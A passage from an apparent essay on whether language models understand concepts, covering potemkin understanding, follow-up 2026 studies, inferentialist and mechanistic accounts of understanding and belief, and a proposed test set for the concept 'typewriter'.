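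The experiment with the Spanish passage most clearly shows a model using a category that it misreports. After the exchange, Claude wrote Spanish while reporting French, much as Jules F. drew a tree while insisting that it was a roof. Claude must still have represented the passage as Spanish in some form, because it continued in Spanish and detected the French sentence. Its wrong report also affected its reasoning, since it named a French author, whereas Jules F. had no such trouble in everyday life.

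## Models that define a category they fail to apply

Some models can explain a category and then misapply it. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when researchers gave it an unfinished ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme. Jules F. had the opposite problem and called a boot a hat but could mime pulling it on.

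### Why a definition is good evidence in people

The poem comes from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will both define haiku incorrectly and write them incorrectly. A teacher can therefore find the mistake with a few questions.

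To make this exact, they consider all the strings of words that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* of the concept gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it does not. Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A keystone is a smallest set of strings *S* such that, for every interpretation *f* that a person might have,

if *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

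A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *c* on a keystone but not on everything else. Here is a simplified example with three strings:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | The definition "5, 7 and 5 syllables" | A 5-7-5 poem | A 5-8-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A mistaken person's | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A model's | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If people had only the first two interpretations, the definition alone would be a keystone, since anyone who got it right would also get the poems right. The model gets the definition right but both poems wrong.

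### How often the models failed

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined 94.2 per cent of the concepts correctly. They then had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example that met extra conditions, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one.

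The potemkin rate counts only concepts that the model had defined correctly:

potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers.

The researchers double this figure for the yes-or-no questions, so that guessing gives a rate of 1. A model that misjudges 3 poems out of 10 therefore has a rate of 0.6. The overall rate for classifying was 0.55, which means the models got about 28 per cent of the answers wrong. The rates for producing examples and for editing were both 0.40, and because these are not doubled, the models got about 40 per cent wrong on each.

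The rates varied a good deal with the subject. These are the percentages of wrong answers for DeepSeek-R1, without the doubling:

| Concepts | Classifying | Producing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 20 | 42 | 58 |
| Game theory | 9 | 63 | 50 |
| Psychological biases | 41 | 18 | 55 |

Some of these failures may have little to do with understanding the concept. To classify biases, the model had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed, for example, "naive cynicism", and the right answer was the one most of three psychologists had given. Competent people could disagree about many such posts. In game theory the right answers can be calculated, and DeepSeek-R1 made few mistakes in classifying. But to produce an example, it might have to construct a game in which a player should choose one action with a given probability, so a wrong example could come from an arithmetic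 error rather than a misunderstanding of the concept. The figures for producing examples are also rough, since each is based on at most 12 answers.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the researchers did not give people the same test. It also complains that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, but it then halves all the rates, although the researchers had doubled only those for classifying. The lack of a human comparison is a serious gap, because the argument depends on what people who can define a concept can do. Many people could probably define an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise, but fail to recognise one.

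The researchers also ran an experiment that needs no human labels or comparison with humans. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether the result was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, a similar model that does not. R1 did worse than V3 at editing, however.

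### Results from 2026

No one seems to have rerun the original test on the models of 2026, but several studies have looked for similar gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models judged whether given items met a specification and also tried to list the acceptable items themselves. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 was much better at judging than at listing. With reasoning switched on, its listing score rose from 0.673 to 0.976 out of 1 on one kind of task, and the gap nearly disappeared. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap shrank to 0.035.

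*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a larger gap. A Llama model recognised a character's state of mind 99.4 per cent of the time, but answered questions that applied it to behaviour correctly only 27.5 per cent of the time. The gap was at least 21 percentage points for every model on this test, though changing how the models ran closed part of it.

The closest successor to the original experiment uses ARC, a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) added five other tasks that use the same rule: writing a program that carries it out, judging whether pairs of grids follow it, inventing a new pair, repairing a faulty pair, and working back from the second grid to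 a possible first one. They tested five models on 400 puzzles, mostly with little reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 88 per cent of the puzzles in the ordinary way but succeeded at all five other tasks on only 38 per cent.

Part of this drop comes simply from combining the tasks. If a model succeeds at each of five tasks 85 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it will succeed at all five only 0.85⁵ = 44 per cent of the time. To separate inconsistency between uses from general unreliability, the researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again. Trying each of the five uses once exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, compared with 20.2 per cent when a single use was tried five times. Repetition alone would therefore reveal most of the failures. Without the task of inventing a pair, which gave unusually variable results, the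 two figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent.

Beger and colleagues also report that when a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong, the two agreed only about a fifth of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. Some agreement is possible only because a program could pass the few examples used to check it and still differ from the intended rule.

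Writing the program was among the hardest of the five uses, although the researchers also checked it on far more grids than the other answers. So in these puzzles the models applied a rule more often than they stated it, the opposite of what happened with the rhyme. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), which tested models on invented laws of physics, one model stated a rule correctly and then dropped or distorted it when it rewrote the rules for use, but the study had only 15 trials. Newer models still sometimes state a rule they fail to apply, or apply one they fail to state, and more reasoning can close some of these gaps.

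### The parrot that says "red"

Whether a model understands a category that it can define but fails to apply depends on what understanding is. The American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom base understanding on inference. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) describes Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "that's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may detect red things as well as any person, but it cannot take part in what Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. It does not infer that a red thing is coloured, or that it is not green.

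Sellars called steps like these material inferences, which are good because of what they are about and not because of their logical form. *Rules and Meaning in Quantum Mechanics* (2023) quotes Brandom's summary of Sellars's view, that "grasp of a concept is mastery of the use of a word". For Brandom, someone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment. If the typist says that the object on the desk is a typewriter, she is committed to its being a machine for printing letters. If a colleague then cuts a slice out of it and eats it, the typist has to take her assertion back.

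An ImageNet classifier is in much the same position as the parrot. Raising the probability of "typewriter keyboard" lowers the probability of "accordion", but this isn't an inference, because the softmax formula makes the probabilities of all the classes sum to one, whether or not the classes exclude each other. A photograph can show both a typewriter keyboard and a desk, and the classifier must divide its probability between them. It would do the same with "typewriter" and "machine", although every typewriter is a machine.

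A language model does far better, since it can usually say what follows from something being a typewriter. But correct definitions are not enough to show that it grasps a concept for Sellars and Brandom, because applying a definition is itself an inference. The third line of GPT-4o's poem did not rhyme with the first, so the poem was not ABAB. GPT-4o accepted the definition of ABAB and accepted that the words did not rhyme, but still offered the poem as an example. People who explain understanding in terms of inference can therefore count this as a failure to grasp the concept, or at least as a weak grasp of it.

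Some followers of Brandom would deny that language models make real assertions. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), models produce candidate moves in the game of reasons, and people decide what standing the moves have. If a model falsely claims that a typewriter needs no ribbon, it loses no credibility it cares about, and the user has to deal with the consequences. This is a stronger reason to deny that models are responsible for what they say than to deny that they understand it, because a castaway whom nobody can hold to account still understands her own words.

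Brandom's position also requires more than skill with sentences. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) uses his distinction between hyper-inferentialism, on which inferences between sentences are enough for meaning, and strong inferentialism, the version he holds, which also includes the perceptions that lead to an assertion and the actions that follow from it. A model trained only on text could fit the first but not the second, while a model that also accepts pictures might fit both. So the parrot's skill is only part of what having the concept *red* requires.

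### Understanding that begins with seeing and doing

One could instead hold that understanding begins with perceptual and practical abilities, and that definitions come later, if at all. Allen's criteria for animal concepts, and those of Newen and Bartels, fit this view, since an animal can meet them by sorting things flexibly and learning from its mistakes. A toddler who fetches her ball and rolls it back understands something about balls that she cannot put into words. On this view, the parrot is closer to having the concept *red* than a text-only model that defines red by its wavelength, and a model that can only define typewriters has the least important part of the concept *typewriter*.

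Current models are weak at some tasks of this kind. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested them on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops or the connected parts of a figure. GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 and Claude Fable 5 solved 3, while three people solved 96 per cent on average. In *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026), programs playing Minecraft failed 36 to 41 per cent of the time even with help finding out what they needed to know. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports that models rely too much on verbal associations when they explain abstract concepts, and that larger models are no closer to people in this respect.

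None of these tasks tests the category *typewriter*, and counting loops seems to have little to do with it. A person blind from birth also shows that someone can have a concept without the perceptual ability that goes with it. She knows that ripe tomatoes are red and that nothing is red and green all over, so it would be wrong to say she has no concept of red. Perhaps understanding requires some contact with the world, but not any particular kind.

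The rhyme experiment is a useful test because its examples are made of words, so a lack of eyes or hands cannot explain GPT-4o's mistake. A lack of ears does not explain it either. Although the model receives tokens and not sounds, it had the information that "out" and "soft" do not rhyme and did not use it when it wrote the line.

### Degrees of understanding and the mechanisms behind them

Both of these views start from what a system can do, whereas Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look inside the model and distinguish three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, which they call conceptual, a model has a "feature", a direction in its activity that responds to one thing under many descriptions. At the next level, it connects features to represent facts, for instance that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the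 highest level, it has replaced memorised facts with a compact procedure that covers them all.

Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Its strongest responses occurred only when the bridge was present. When researchers greatly increased the feature's activity and asked Claude what its physical form was, Claude answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this as evidence that the feature affects behaviour rather than merely correlating with the bridge. They add that training selects features for their effects, so it may have given this one the function of representing the bridge, in which case the feature could misrepresent. The problem of the frog applies here too, because training might equally have selected the feature for helping to predict the next word.

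Queloz and Beckmann reply directly to Mancoridis and colleagues in a later paper, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026). They argue that we expect explaining and doing to go together because they usually do in people, but that separate mechanisms may produce them in a language model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the answer is near 92, and the other works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, a correct method taught in school but not how it did the sum.

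On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from "sound circuitry", meaning mechanisms that reflect the structure of the subject well enough for us to trust the result. A model can fail to meet this standard because it has no such mechanism, or because the mechanism stays inactive, misrepresents the case, or is outweighed by others. They cite a model that had learned an accurate map of Manhattan from taxi routes but lost track of its position on unusual journeys. Another model had a mechanism for judging whether an argument was valid, but mechanisms that responded to how plausible the argument sounded could override it.

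Understanding therefore varies in *depth*, which is how accurate and general the mechanisms are, and in *hold*, which is how reliably they control what the model does. GPT-4o's understanding of rhyme might be deep but have a poor hold. But nobody has traced what happened inside GPT-4o when it wrote "soft", and Queloz and Beckmann accept that we cannot tell from behaviour alone which of these faults was responsible. Much of their evidence also comes from small models.

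Their account also makes understanding relative to a task. A model could understand typewriters for the task of defining them but not for the task of sorting them, and whether one carries over to the other is an empirical question. This suits a doctor who only wants to know whether to trust a diagnosis. But it gives up the idea, which Evans and Heck thought essential to concepts, that the same ability is at work whenever someone thinks of a thing as a typewriter.

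### When an internal state is a belief

A model that defines a typewriter correctly may or may not believe the definition. Davidson denied that animals have beliefs because they lack language, but that reason hardly applies to a language model. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give four criteria for counting a representation in a model as a belief. A researcher could apply them to a direction in the model's activity that seems to give every sentence a probability of being true.

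- *Accuracy*: the probabilities should mostly be high for true sentences and low for false ones.
- *Coherence*: they should fit together. If "a typewriter needs a ribbon" gets 0.9, "a typewriter does not need a ribbon" should get 0.1.
- *Uniformity*: the same direction should work for sentences about typewriters, rivers and arithmetic.
- *Use*: the model should use this information when it produces its answers.

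Accuracy alone is not enough, because a direction may separate true sentences from false ones in one collection by accident and fail on the next. Coherence alone is even weaker, because if we swap the two probabilities in the example, so that the true sentence gets 0.1 and the false one 0.9, they still add up to 1. A direction that tracked the contents of a particular encyclopaedia could also be perfectly coherent without being what the model believes. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to show uniformity only to some degree, and they note that on many accounts belief requires no internal representation at all.

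By these criteria, a state that guided GPT-4o's explanation of ABAB but not its writing would be used in one task and not in the other. Whether to call it a belief then depends on how widely a belief must be used. The typist's belief affects what she says, does and expects. A state that affects only definitions is much less like her belief than the state that guided Jules F.'s gestures is.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to find a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or thinking it likely *that* something is so. Finding a concept in the system is not enough. The concept *typewriter* is involved in believing that there is a typewriter on the desk, in doubting it and in wishing that there were one, so an active typewriter feature does not show which of these states the model is in, if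 any. Similarly, increasing the activity of the bridge feature made Claude claim to be the bridge, but this does not show that Claude believed it.

Chalmers sets a goal of "thought logging", which means recording all the relevant attitudes in a system over time. For the typewriter, the log would have to contain whole propositions, such as "the thing on the desk is a typewriter", and the system's attitude to each. A probe that shows only that typewriters are somehow present in the model's activity identifies neither the proposition nor the attitude.

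### A test set for "typewriter"

These accounts disagree about what matters most, but together they suggest how to distinguish between a model that labels typewriters, one that defines them, and one that understands them. The tests below require a model that accepts both pictures and text.

**Questions**

- What is a typewriter, and how does it differ from a printer?
- Could something without a keyboard be a typewriter?

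**Sorting and making**

- Sort photographs of an ordinary typewriter, an index typewriter, a crushed typewriter, a typewriter-shaped cake, a computer keyboard and an adding machine. A short caption says what the cake is made of.
- Sort written descriptions of the same things that never use their names.
- Change as little as possible in a description of a computer so that it describes a typewriter.
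- Describe a new kind of typewriter. In a separate conversation, decide whether that description fits a typewriter.

**Inferences**

- There is a power cut. Which of the machines in the office can still produce a letter?
- A typist puts carbon paper between two sheets and types on a manual typewriter that has no ribbon. What is on each sheet?

**Interventions**

- Find the feature for typewriters and replace its activity with that of the feature for sewing machines. Ask what the machine needs next.
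- Remove only the information about typewriters, as in Harding's test of whether a network uses it.

In the carbon paper question, the typewriter has no ribbon, so the top sheet stays almost blank, but the force of the keys still prints the letters on the sheet beneath. This is hard to answer by association, because a missing ribbon suggests that nothing gets printed. Each such question should have a twin with a different answer, such as the same typewriter with a ribbon but no carbon paper. A model that guesses between two answers on each question will get both right only a quarter of the time.

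The tests should give the following pattern:

| Test | A model that labels | A model that defines | A model that understands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary typewriter in a photograph | right | unreliable | right |
| Definition | no answer | right | right |
| Index typewriter and cake | often wrong | often wrong | right |
| Judging its own example | no answer | often contradicts itself | agrees with itself |
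| Power cut and carbon paper | no answer | right only on familiar questions | right |
| Swapping in "sewing machine" | only the label changes | only the definition changes | the model asks for cloth instead of paper |

The experimenter should also give the tests to people, which Mancoridis and colleagues did not do. Many adults under thirty have probably never used a typewriter, and some will get the carbon paper question wrong. She should repeat each question several times, to avoid mistaking unreliability for a missing concept, and run the models both with and without time to reason. If a model fails only when it has to answer immediately, it may have the concept but need time to reason before it can apply it.

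A model might pass every test except the interventions, where swapping one feature changes its definitions, swapping a second changes how it sorts photographs, and swapping a third changes its answers about ribbons. Queloz and Beckmann could still say that it understands typewriters, provided each mechanism is sound and reliably in control. For Heck, the model would resemble the creature with a hundred unconnected abilities. An experimenter could test whether what the model learns in one task helps it in another. For example, they could tell it about an invented typewriter that prints with heat instead of ink, then check whether it still says the machine needs a ribbon.
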